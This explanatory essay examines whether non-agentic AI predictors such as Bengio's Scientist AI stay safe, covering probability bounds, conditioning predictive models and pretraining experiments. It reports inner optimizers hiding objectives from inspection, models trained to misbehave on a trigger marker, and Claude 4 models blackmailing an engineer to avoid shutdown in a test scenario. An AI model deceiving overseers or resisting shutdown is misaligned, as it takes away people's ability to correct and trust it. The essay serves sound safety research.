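| Predict events in fixed records | A high probability for what happened | Nothing |

A system at the top of the table has to handle setbacks and people who oppose it to get a good score. Training will favour whatever internal machinery does this well, and a persistent goal would probably help. A system at the bottom can get the best possible score without causing anything to happen. MacDermott places today's reinforcement learning for language models well below the company example, because the tasks are shorter and less connected to the outside world.

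Developers can unintentionally move a predictor up this range if they choose between versions using data that those versions have influenced, as in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues.

MacDermott also mentions an important exception. A system trained only to imitate the outputs of a powerful agent could itself become an agent, even though the training signal would depend directly on the system's outputs. The chess network is a harmless example of the same effect. It never received a reward for winning, but it learned to look ahead by copying a program that searched for wins. Predictors trained on human writing also learn from agents, so the form of the training signal can't by itself show that they are safe.

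MacDermott doesn't rule out an agent arising entirely by accident at the bottom of the range, but he argues that this is much less likely there than at the top, which seems right. His ranking doesn't include probabilities, so "much less likely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a billion.

### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to limit this chance mathematically. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind their guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering. This definition depends only on the predictor's effects, so a predictor with an internal goal but no harmful effects would count as safe.

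Imagine that developers could list all the predictors they might get by choosing a network's starting settings at random, and group them by their training loss. Some share of each group would be dangerous. Let R be the largest such share in any group. Training doesn't choose at random, so it may favour the dangerous members of a group. Let C be the largest factor by which training can raise their share. Then, at every step of training,

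chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To prove this, suppose training has a 30% chance of ending up in one group and a 70% chance of ending up in another. The dangerous share of each group is at most C × R, so the total chance of a dangerous result is at most 0.3 × C × R + 0.7 × C × R, which is C × R. The same reasoning works for any number of groups.

If R is 10⁻⁹ and C is 10³, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is instead 10⁹, the bound is 1 and provides no guarantee, because every probability is at most 1.

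Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality, assuming that C exists. They argue, but don't prove, that R and C should both be small, and acknowledge that neither can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could test the claim that R is small by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor acting as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

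0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the calculation's result depends almost entirely on mistakes being independent, and one flaw can cause thousands of them. A predictor that gave the same chance of harm whether or not the chatbot sent a reply would estimate no added risk, so the guardrail would approve everything. If the chatbot were harmful and even one predictor in a million at some level of loss had this flaw, R would be at least 10⁻⁶.

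Developers would probably catch such a crude flaw, especially because the proposal requires them to train on safety questions. The flaw would matter most among predictors with a high loss, which nobody should deploy. The paper's appendix gives a finer bound that treats each level of loss separately. But a subtler flaw, such as an inner optimizer with a bad objective, could have the same kind of effect.

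The appendix also shows how sensitive R is to the assumptions. Its simplest case assumes that random predictors with the same loss spread their errors evenly in all directions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions are critical for safety, so that on average 1% of a predictor's squared error falls on them. If causing harm requires half of the error to fall there, the formula puts the dangerous share of predictors below 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰. If harm requires only 2%, the upper limit is about three in a billion. If it requires 1.2%, the limit is 39%, which is too high to be useful. Bengio and colleagues warn that the advantage can also collapse if many networks share the kind of errors that matter for safety.

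### Can rarity protect against training?

Bengio gave a simpler version of the argument in a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. In the board game Go, perhaps one move in a hundred is good, and a player might need a hundred good moves to win. The probability of making them all by moving at random would be 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio argues that predictors capable of steering people towards a difficult goal are similarly rare, so training is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

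But AI systems do learn to win at Go, because training rewards them for winning. In the bound, C can be enormous when training favours the rare behaviour. Rarity therefore protects people only if training does not favour that behaviour, which is why consequence-invariant training matters so much to the argument.

Removing the direct signal doesn't guarantee a small C. Training could still favour dangerous predictors if a feature that improves accuracy tended to come with dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues consider this possible but expect any such connection to be accidental and limited. Hubinger and colleagues' argument suggests it could be systematic. If compact internal searches improve prediction, and many of those searches have the wrong objective, training would favour them for their accuracy.

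A commenter on the 2025 proposal imagined developers repeatedly setting a network's weights at random until the network happened to predict well. The commenter didn't think people would consider this safer than ordinary training. This method would have C = 1 in the bound, since the developers would be drawing directly from the random predictors with a low loss. It would be safe only if nearly all of those predictors were safe, and nobody has measured whether they are for predictors anywhere near as capable as LawZero hopes to build.

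Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result that makes no assumption about C, for readers who doubt that it is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the correct probabilities given its starting assumptions and data. If a guardrail using those probabilities would be safe, the real system becomes safe in the limit. But real training stops before that limit, and the bound was supposed to cover the predictors that training produces along the way.

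### What might a predictor represent but never report?

A predictor could have information, or an objective, that doesn't show up in its answers. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues try to reduce this problem by adding an Explainer, a model that proposes written statements that might explain the evidence. The predictor assigns each statement a probability, and these probabilities contribute to its final answer. If the predictor relies on a claim that can be put into words, people should be able to find and check it.

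They concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem. The network may contain representations that have no equivalent in words and never appear in the explanations. In particular, an inner optimizer in its weights could give generally sensible explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that the optimizer would have to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, and that predictors that do this are rare. So the case against a hidden optimizer depends on the same unproved claims about R and C.

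In his talk, Bengio settled for a more limited kind of honesty. The predictor's answers might leave out something it had learned, but with enough data and computation, people could trust its high-confidence answers. A guardrail could then block any action that the predictor wasn't confident was safe. This would make some hidden knowledge harmless, but it would also block useful actions. The guardrail wouldn't help if an inner optimizer made the predictor confidently wrong about the few questions that mattered.

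In the chess experiments, Sandmann and colleagues could read a winning move from the middle of a network that went on to play a different one. They couldn't have discovered this from its output alone, but they already knew the winning move. Developers inspecting a predictor for a hidden objective wouldn't know what to look for, and the objective might produce the same answers as honest prediction in every test they thought to run.

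## Can a predictor take on the goals of the agents it predicts?

A predictor can write what a hostile agent would write without having any goals of its own. To continue a text accurately, it has to estimate who is writing and what that author would say next. If the author is trying to manipulate readers, an accurate continuation will manipulate them too. This danger would remain even if developers knew the network contained no inner optimizer.

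*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the argument. It treats a language model as a predictor of the text that people might collect from the world. Given that the text in a prompt exists, the model estimates what comes after it. The paper calls this conditioning.

### Who would have written this paper?

Suppose the hospital that wants to cure cancer types the top of a scientific paper into such a predictor, with the title "A general cure for cancer", the name of a leading journal and the date 2060. The predictor then estimates what text would follow, which depends on who writes papers in 2060.

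Say the predictor expects humans to write 90% of papers that year, harmless AI systems 9%, and hostile AI systems 1%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an AI wrote a paper of quality Q is

P(AI | Q) = P(Q | AI) × 0.1 / [P(Q | AI) × 0.1 + P(Q | human) × 0.9].

The table uses invented figures for how often each kind of author writes a paper this good.

| What the prompt asks for | Human papers this good | AI papers this good | Chance that an AI wrote it |
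|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary paper | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 10% |
| One of the year's best papers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 85% |
| A general cure for cancer | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 99.9% |

If hostile and harmless AI systems write equally good papers, asking a predictor for a paper on the cure raises the chance that its author is hostile from 1% to about 10%. But a hostile AI might guess what people will ask predictors for and publish papers to match. If it always did, the chance that the author is hostile would be about 92%.

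When AI systems produce the best work more often than people do, better work is more likely to have an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, whose players were probably human in 1990 but almost certainly computers by 2022. A predictor trained on text from late 2026 would have a similar reason to credit an AI with the proof of a famous conjecture.

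They also found an early sign of this in OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model wrote a short article about the future of AI, and when the researchers prompted it to say who had written it, it answered "an AI writer". But OpenAI had trained this model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

A predictor much less capable than the author it imitates can only guess what that author would write, so the hospital might get a useless cure instead of a clever trap. Hubinger and colleagues reply that nobody should trust a human researcher who was doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence, either. That is a good reason to distrust the paper, but one mediocre imitation is unlikely to be catastrophic. Hubinger and colleagues describe an existential risk only when they imagine hundreds of such researchers. The danger grows as predictors get better at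 the imitation.

The predictor may also treat the date as false. GPT-3.5 tended to write from the standpoint of the present, and it often classified news articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic. A model like that would probably treat the hospital's paper as fiction and write something harmless and useless. Predictions of real future research would be valuable, so developers have a reason to fix this, perhaps by labelling all training text with its real date.

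Asking for a paper published today doesn't avoid the problem, because a sudden cure for cancer is so unlikely that a secret, very capable AI becomes a comparatively good explanation for it.

### Steering the predictor towards human authors

Hubinger and colleagues assume that operators can only add text to the prompt, and can't ask the predictor what is true or who is really writing. Their basic proposal is to choose text that makes a human author likely.

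For example, the hospital could add news reports that a solar flare had destroyed the world's chip factories in 2030. A predictor that believed the reports would expect fewer powerful AI systems in 2060. The disaster can be made up, as long as the predictor finds it plausible.

But every added report makes the whole prompt less likely, and a hostile AI that already existed could have faked the reports. Let m be the probability that the predictor gives to such an AI existing now, and let c be the probability of seeing the prompt's text if there isn't one. If the AI would certainly fake this text, the chance that it is behind the prompt is

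m / (m + (1 − m)c).

Suppose m is 0.1%. If c is 1%, the chance is about 9%. If the hospital adds so many reassuring details that c falls to 0.01%, the chance rises to about 91%. Operators therefore can't safely use a prompt that is less likely than the hostile AI they are trying to exclude. But this assumes the AI would always fake this exact text, which is very pessimistic. If it would do so only one time in a thousand, a prompt could be a thousand times less likely and carry the same risk.

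Developers could reduce m by training only on older text, from a time when a hidden superintelligence was less plausible, but the model would then know nothing about recent science. They could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model would learn that people write all the text it sees. Some AI text would probably remain, and a hostile AI could also persuade people to write what it wanted.

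Another remedy is to divide the research into parts that people could plausibly finish in a year. The operators would have to request the parts separately, because a prompt containing a year of research completed overnight looks suspicious. But if each request has an independent 1% chance of producing a hostile author's work, 100 requests have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. The risk grows much less with each added request if the predictor is sure whether hostile AI systems are common, because then nearly all of the requests are safe or nearly all are dangerous.

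The hospital could also describe a future in which every laboratory builds AI by a safe method. An AI author would then probably be harmless, but the hospital would need to know which methods are safe. If it knew that, it could recommend those methods in the real world.

The simplest remedy is to request easier work. Hubinger and colleagues think that conditioning can't safely produce work beyond what any conceivable group of humans could do, because a predictor would almost certainly attribute such work to an AI. They also advise against requesting work that is too hard for the model, since this makes it more likely to predict an AI author without improving the answer.

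Despite these problems, they considered careful conditioning the "safest known way" to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. Because prediction is a simple objective, they expected it to be easier to train a model to really pursue prediction than to pursue a more complicated goal. They claimed only that conditioning was safer than other known methods. They noted that if operators simply ask about the future, a predictor is safe only when hostile AI is already unlikely. Their remedies are meant to make a predictor useful even when hostile AI is more likely.

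### Do models learn to misbehave from text about AI?

Hubinger and colleagues advise against having a predictor write as an AI, but this is roughly how companies make chatbots. They take a model trained on text and train it further to respond as an AI assistant. The descriptions of AI systems in its training text may then affect how it behaves.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that training a model on text predicting that powerful AI will have bad goals could make the model more likely to adopt such goals. The prediction would fulfil itself through the training data, rather than through people's reactions, as self-fulfilling forecasts about banks or elections do. Turner called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

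Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on different text about AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

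The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two options. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The artificial documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503.

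| What the model read | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a large effect, even on questions they didn't cover. The evidence that bad documents do harm is much weaker. A model choosing at random would choose badly half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The extra bad documents also made no difference on questions they didn't cover. Removing AI content helped, which is better support for Turner's hypothesis, but adding good examples helped far more.

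All four models then received the same further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on the bad documents now did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what the hypothesis suggests. Tice and colleagues think earlier exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for the later training to suppress.

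That training could also wear off. In a forum post about *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers report that fine-tuning on harmless material moved the models back towards their earlier rates of bad choices, so models that had read mostly good examples behaved better and models that had read bad ones behaved worse.

The experiment had only one training run per condition, and its models chose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world. It also left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading companies use. The results suggest that text used early in training can influence a model after later training, but they don't show how long that influence would last in a frontier system.

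It is also unclear when developers should add good examples. Tice and colleagues found that adding them only in the last 1% of the initial training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After the later training, the model given examples only at the end chose badly 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model given them throughout. But in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit from starting early. They added short comments to about a tenth of their training documents. In these comments, an assistant reflected on the text in light of a written set of values.

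On moral dilemmas with a risky option, starting the comments early beat starting them late by about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 19 points in one with 3 billion. The larger model also had more training data. Late comments were enough to help the models resist users who tried to trick them into giving harmful answers. The benefits shrank if later training didn't teach the model to speak as the same assistant. Comments in the assistant's own voice may work differently from documents about other AI systems, which could explain why the two teams disagree about timing.

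Anthropic has evidence from much more capable models. In a fictional scenario, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Most of that training consisted of ordinary chats, so when a model was using tools in a dramatic situation, it relied on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

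Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of the documents about Claude's principles lasted through reinforcement learning. The drop in blackmail is fairly good evidence that a model can act out a character's wish to survive. It doesn't show that frightening stories caused the original problem, because good stories might help whatever the cause. The researchers also don't know which features of the stories mattered.

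Young describes a related experiment on a larger model, Nemotron 120B. Researchers trained it on documents about AI systems that can misbehave when a special marker appears but otherwise behave well. The model learned to misbehave selectively, as the documents described.

These experiments show that a model told to act as an AI draws on what it has read about AI. This is one step in the argument that asking for better work makes a model more likely to write as a hostile AI, but none of the experiments tests that conclusion.

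AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that any one text, such as a published warning about AI, is too small a part of the training data to matter much. The numbers from Tice and colleagues support this. Even their smallest dose of text was about 500 million tokens (pieces of words), or about 250,000 essays of 2,000 tokens each. Some critics of AI safety research might still conclude that people should stop publishing warnings, but Turner thinks developers should change the training data and pessimists should keep sharing their opinions.

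Removing everything about dangerous AI from the training data would make a model less able to help align other AI systems. As a commenter on Turner's post noted, that work requires knowledge of how AI systems can go wrong. A predictor that serves as a guardrail, for instance, needs to recognize deception. Ideally, it would learn how deceivers behave without ever answering as a deceiver would.

### Recording who said what

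In their Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues want developers to convert all training text into two kinds of records. One kind states a fact, such as a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven theorem. The other states that a particular source said something at a particular time. Most text would become the second kind. The predictor would treat the source's claim as a separate statement and use all the evidence to estimate the probability that it is true. Users would then ask for that probability instead of a continuation of the text.

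When a text predictor continues a transcript in which a chatbot writes, "I don't want to be switched off," it has to write as the chatbot, and might plead with the chatbot's operators or threaten them. In the Scientist AI's training data, the same sentence would become something like "On 3 May 2025, chatbot A wrote: 'I don't want to be switched off.'" The word "I" then clearly refers to chatbot A, and the sentence is evidence about that chatbot.

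Suppose users want to know whether chatbot A would resist being switched off, and the probability before anyone saw the transcript was 5%. If it would resist, there is an 80% chance that it would write such a sentence. If it wouldn't, the chance is still 40%, because chatbots imitate science fiction. The probability that it would resist is then

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 0.095.

The sentence raises the probability from 5% to about 10%. The forecast might make the operators more careful with chatbot A, and the predictor hasn't had to express any wish to survive.

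The hospital could likewise ask the predictor how likely a certain drug is to shrink a certain tumour, so the predictor wouldn't have to model the author of a paper from 2060. If a hostile AI had recommended the drug, the predictor would treat the recommendation as a claim from an unreliable source. Hubinger and colleagues assumed operators couldn't ask this kind of direct question about facts.

Users could still bring the problem back by asking what a paper from 2060 would say, because an accurate answer might again be text written by a hostile AI. Somebody also has to think of the drug before the predictor can assess it. If a scaffold gets its ideas from an ordinary language model, that model could imitate a hostile author, although the predictor would at least assess each idea separately.

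### Can knowledge about deceivers carry over?

In the forum discussion of the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, a critic worried that a model learning to predict deceptive agents might recognize that its own situation is similar to theirs and become deceptive itself.

Some evidence suggests that a model can adopt behaviour that its training data describes in the third person. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training models on third-person stories about human characters could transfer the characters' traits to the AI assistant. The documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, such as news articles and plot summaries, were mostly about other AI systems, but they also changed how the models answered as themselves.

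Those models had all learned to continue text, and they had a character, the assistant, that could take on the traits. The Scientist AI would have no such character and would only return probabilities. To behave like a deceiver, it would have to report probabilities that differed from its best estimates, and training would penalize this wherever it made the predictions less accurate. This makes the transfer less likely, but nobody has tested whether it happens. One way to start would be to fine-tune an existing language model on the converted records, as Bengio and colleagues suggest doing for comparison.

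A more basic difficulty is that Bengio and colleagues have specified what the conversion must achieve but haven't provided a finished algorithm. Software would have to sort an enormous amount of text into confirmed facts and claims, and many cases are unclear. For example, a patient's recovery recorded in a hospital database might be a measurement or just a nurse's opinion. Bengio and colleagues would treat unclear cases as claims, which is cautious but leaves few confirmed facts outside science and mathematics.

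The predictor would then have to learn what "true" means mostly from patterns in what people say. If a thousand doctors report that a drug causes a rash, the simplest explanation may be that it does, but they may also have all read the same textbook. A predictor could learn to treat "this is true" as "experts would say this", and it would then go back to imitating people even when users asked about facts. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually provide the better explanation, because one fact can account for many different claims. They say this assumption needs testing.

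The software that does the conversion will also make mistakes. If it wrongly marked one in a million of ten billion claims as facts, the predictor would learn from 10,000 unverified claims as if they were verified. Bengio and colleagues propose checking the data for suspicious records and having the system express more uncertainty or decline to answer. Their argument also assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the system, but a hostile AI might try to steer future predictors by publishing text for them to learn from.

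## Does the case against restricting agency depend on expecting optimization to appear anyway?

Part of it does. Critics of restricting agency argue that it is not enough to prevent a catastrophe, that it brings no real gain in safety, or that it won't hold because somebody else will build agents. The second claim usually depends on expecting optimization to appear whatever designers intend. The other two could be true even if every oracle stayed as its designers planned.

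### Not enough, no gain, or won't hold?

Suppose a government lets hospitals use oracles but bans agents. One critic points out that a poisoner could still question an oracle. This shows that the ban isn't enough, though it might still prevent most of the harm. Another critic expects the oracles to develop goals and manipulate the doctors who consult them, in which case the ban achieves almost nothing. A third expects a company abroad to build an agent that causes the disaster the ban was meant to prevent, which could happen even if the oracles were safe.

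Matt MacDermott has complained that people slide between these claims, which he called a motte and bailey. In his account, people say that safe non-agentic AI is difficult to build, but when challenged, they retreat to saying that somebody else will surely build agentic AI, which is much easier to defend.

A commenter raised Branwen's argument that agents outcompete tools. MacDermott answered that this belongs to the fallback position, since it shows at most that it's hard to build a safe non-agentic AI before someone else builds an agent. He thought the fallback had very different practical implications from the original position. If oracles can be made safe and the only problem is other people's agents, he thought it would be an excellent plan to build an oracle and ask it how to deal with those agents.

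An exchange on the AI Alignment Forum shows how easily the claims get mixed up. One participant wrote that developers who avoid reinforcement learning and similar methods probably won't get agents for a long time. Ediz Ucar replied about the world as a whole, saying that agents would soon follow any powerful oracle: "Someone will make them, even if you do not." The first participant, who had been describing only what a careful developer would get, didn't disagree.

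The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* bases its argument on what other people will build, without any claim about hidden goals. Some people see the good behaviour of language models as evidence against older warnings about AI. The post argues that most of those warnings still work if "AI" is replaced by "agentic goal-maximising AIs", and that people will eventually build such systems.

MacDermott's complaint doesn't show that either claim is false, and a critic can consistently believe both, but the two claims need different evidence. A survey of what AI companies are selling provides a lot of evidence about whether a restriction will hold, but very little about whether a predictor will develop goals.

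### Where is the optimization?

The table lists the main dangers, where each needs optimization to take place, and which conclusion it supports.

| Danger | Where the optimization is | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast changes the event it describes | Nowhere | Not enough |
| A predictor picks forecasts that steer events | Inside the system | No gain |
| A predictor develops a goal of its own | Inside the system | No gain |
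| People follow a plan that works but does terrible harm | In the answer | No gain on very hard tasks, otherwise not enough |
| A predictor writes what a hostile AI would write | In the answer | No gain on very hard tasks, otherwise not enough |
| Someone asks for help with a crime | In the people who use it | Not enough |
| People put a predictor in a loop and make an agent | In the people who use it and their software | Not enough, or won't hold |
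| A competitor builds an agent from scratch | In somebody else's system | Won't hold |

Optimization is "in the answer" when something selected the answer for its success, even if the predictor has no goals. The selection could come from a search through possible plans, or from the skill of the author whose writing the predictor is imitating.

Only two of the eight dangers need optimization to arise inside the system, but those two can still matter because the dangers differ enormously in how bad they could get. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* sorts AI risks into malicious use, structural risks such as arms races, accidents, and risks from systems whose goals conflict with their operators' goals. It identifies this last group as the clearest cases of existential catastrophe. If that is right, a restriction that worked only against goals inside the system would still remove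 much of the worst risk.

### Misuse can justify a wider restriction

Two common objections to building oracles instead of agents are that people could misuse the oracles or convert them into agents. Both objections support a stricter rule at least as well as they support having no rule. If thieves keep stealing opioids from a hospital's locked cabinet, the hospital is more likely to buy a better lock and check who has the keys than to conclude that locks are useless.

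Bengio and colleagues draw the stricter conclusion, calling for secure access to the Scientist AI as well as guardrails and laws. *AI Safety* likewise treats a non-agentic predictor as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

A critic who argues from misuse that there should be no restriction needs a further premise, such as that the wider restriction is unenforceable or has drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Both premises are plausible for predictors that anyone can download, but less so for one that a company runs on its own computers and can monitor. Neither depends on goals appearing inside the predictor.

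### An invented calculation

The numbers in this section are made up, and only the way they combine matters. Suppose an unrestricted agent has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. An oracle without goals has a 2% chance, because of misuse, self-fulfilling forecasts and so on. Let q be the chance that goal-seeking appears in the oracle anyway, and assume it is then as dangerous as the agent. The risk under restriction is

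(1 − q) × 0.02 + q × 0.20.

This comes to 0.038 if q is 0.1, 0.11 if q is 0.5, and 0.182 if q is 0.9. So two people who agree about everything except q could disagree about whether the restriction removes about four-fifths of the risk (if q is 0.1) or less than a tenth (if q is 0.9).

Now let the oracle's own risk vary. Call it r.

| Oracle's own risk (r) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
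| 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.11 | 0.182 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.18 | 0.182 | 0.19 | 0.198 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The reduction in risk is (1 − q) × (0.20 − r). Once r reaches 0.20, the restriction does not reduce the risk, even if goals are certain not to appear.

In practice people would reject it sooner, because agents can do useful things that oracles can't. If losing those benefits is as bad as five extra percentage points of risk, the restriction is worthwhile only when

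(1 − q) × (0.20 − r) > 0.05.

When r is 0.02, this holds as long as q is below about 0.72, so the decision depends on q. When r is 0.15 or more, it never holds, so a critic with that view of oracles can reject the restriction without having any opinion about inner goals.

Other people's agents add one more factor. Let s be the chance that somebody builds an unrestricted agent despite the restriction, and suppose the world then faces the full 20% risk. The reduction becomes

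(1 − s) × (1 − q) × (0.20 − r).

People who say a restriction won't hold think s is close to 1. People who say it has no benefit think q is close to 1 or r is close to 0.20. The claim that a restriction isn't enough requires only that one of the three be above zero. That is almost certainly true, but it is no reason to reject the restriction.

If s is 0.8, q is 0.1 and r is 0.02, the risk is about 0.168, so the restriction helps only a little. MacDermott's plan of asking the oracle for help could change this. If an honest oracle's advice reduced the danger from other people's agents from 20% to 12%, the total risk would fall to 0.11. But with the same plan and a q of 0.9, the total would be 0.19, because an oracle with goals of its own can't be relied on for advice. So even someone who is sure that other people will build agents has a reason to care about q.

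### Why an honest oracle might still be risky

A value of 2% for the oracle's own risk is easy to write down but hard to justify. One problem is that people would ask an oracle a huge number of questions. The guardrail proposed by Bengio and colleagues checks each answer separately. Suppose it allows any answer that raises the odds of harm by no more than 1%. If a thousand answers each raised the odds by 1%, and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise by a factor of

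1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000.

A harm with odds of one in a million would then have about a 2% chance of happening. This is an extreme case, since most answers have nothing to do with any given harm. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable effect. They say anyone deploying the system would have to show how the risk of individual answers relates to their combined effect, perhaps by setting a fixed limit on the total risk across all answers. They leave the details to future work.

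Their safety theorem also leaves out harm from honest mistakes, such as when a predictor has too little data to identify a dangerous drug. These omissions mean that a proof about hidden goals would leave r largely unknown, but they don't suggest that the oracle's own risk is anywhere near an agent's.

### What each side has to believe

Bengio's case depends on a low q, which he defends by arguing that agentic predictors are rare. But he doesn't claim a low q is enough. In the interview with Wiblin for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him. Every figure in the table is too high by that standard, including 0.038, so it makes sense that he also wants treaties.

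He also thinks that evidence for a low q would make a restriction more likely to hold. In his view, companies race partly because they know of no method that is both competitive and strongly guaranteed to be safe. If one existed, companies would benefit commercially from using it, and governments could require it without fear of falling behind. Reducing q in the calculation would then also reduce s.

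Wiblin raised a different objection with Bengio. If AI companies now run a 50% risk of disaster, and fixing their most reckless mistakes would bring it down to 10%, a perfect alternative could then remove only the last ten percentage points, a quarter of the reduction from the fixes. Similarly, in the invented example, if ordinary safety work cut an agent's risk from 20% to 8%, an oracle would be safer than the improved agent only if q were below one third (assuming the same work did nothing for an oracle with goals). Bengio replied that people should pursue both the fixes and the alternative, and that patching current systems is a game of cat and mouse that he doesn't expect developers to win reliably.

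MacDermott's argument depends on a much weaker assumption than Bengio's. His ranking of training methods requires only that a system trained to predict fixed records be substantially less likely to develop goals than one trained to raise a company's share price. He asked how anybody could think the probability was about the same for every training method.

The critic who debated him in the forum discussion didn't think that. The critic guessed that the proposals "all do push away from agency" and called the direction promising, but saw no assurance of safety and no "fundamental advantages". These views are consistent if q rises with ability, and the critic expected basically all the proposed safeguards to break down at superhuman levels. If q were 0.1 for a predictor as good as a human expert and 0.9 for one far beyond any human, the restriction would help a lot at the expert level but hardly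 at all at the superhuman level, where it would matter most.

Bengio and colleagues say their training objective has a single best solution. One of the critic's reasons is that several models of the world might nevertheless fit the same data and give different, equally consistent answers. A superintelligent system could then pick whichever model suited it, and nobody could tell that it was choosing.

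Averaging over the models is supposed to prevent this. Suppose two theories fit all the records on a drug equally well, one implying that it's safe and the other that it causes heart failure after ten years. A system that picks one theory could report a risk of either 0% or 100%, but a system that gives them equal weight has to report 50%, and a guardrail would probably block the drug. Averaging removes the choice, provided the system computes the average exactly. Real predictors only approximate it, so the critic's worry still applies to any difference between the approximation and the true average. The starting weights also affect the answer, so people would have to trust whoever chose them.

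Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree in their 2026 overview, so the critic's objection to a sharp line between agents and other systems is weaker against their proposal. Treating agency this way makes the proposal more realistic, but it also means nobody can identify a level of agency below which a system is safe.

Soares and Yudkowsky think the danger lies in the work people want done. As John Wentworth puts it in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", and people mistakenly look for it in the AI that makes the decisions. On this view, a plan powerful enough to end the danger from AI is hazardous wherever it comes from, so r is close to 0.20 for that kind of task even if q is zero.

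Their argument therefore requires optimization to appear somewhere, because they think nobody can do such work without it, but it doesn't require goals to arise by accident. If the predictor doesn't do the optimizing, the optimization must come from the plan, the software or the people. In this broader sense, their case depends more than anyone else's on the belief that optimization will appear anyway.

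But the argument covers only very hard tasks. If a hospital wants to know which of ten existing drugs suits a patient, somebody has already found the candidates and the oracle only has to compare them. Restricting agency and limiting what people ask for could together keep r low, though this would mean giving up the most ambitious uses. Soares and Yudkowsky would reply that those uses are the ones that could save the world. That is a reason to think the restriction isn't enough, but it could still make ordinary uses safer.

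### Would an oracle need more computing power?

Extra computing power could bring back the agency that a gentler training method removes. The commenter who raised this objection called the reduction in agency at a fixed amount of computing power the "direct effect". Extra computing power has the opposite effect, which matters whenever outside pressure forces developers to reach a given level of ability.

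To see how large this could be, suppose each unit of computing power has an independent 2% chance of producing goal-seeking. The original figures for the agent and the oracle then give the following results.

| Computing power needed | Chance of goal-seeking (q) | Risk under restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| 10 units | 0.18 | 0.053 |
| 100 units | 0.87 | 0.176 |

The restriction keeps most of its benefit if the oracle needs ten times as much computing power as an agent, but loses most of it if the oracle needs a hundred times as much. The objection therefore depends on a large gap in efficiency as well as a tendency for goals to appear as systems scale up.

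Bengio doubts there is a large gap. He told 80,000 Hours that the Scientist AI can use the same kinds of networks and the same raw data as today's models, so he doesn't expect the cost to be very different. He thinks it might be more capable, because its training encourages it to reason in explicit steps and to learn causal relationships that hold when circumstances change. Wiblin asked why, if so, companies weren't already investing in the approach. Bengio answered that they were distracted by competition and didn't really understand it, because he hadn't yet published the mathematics.

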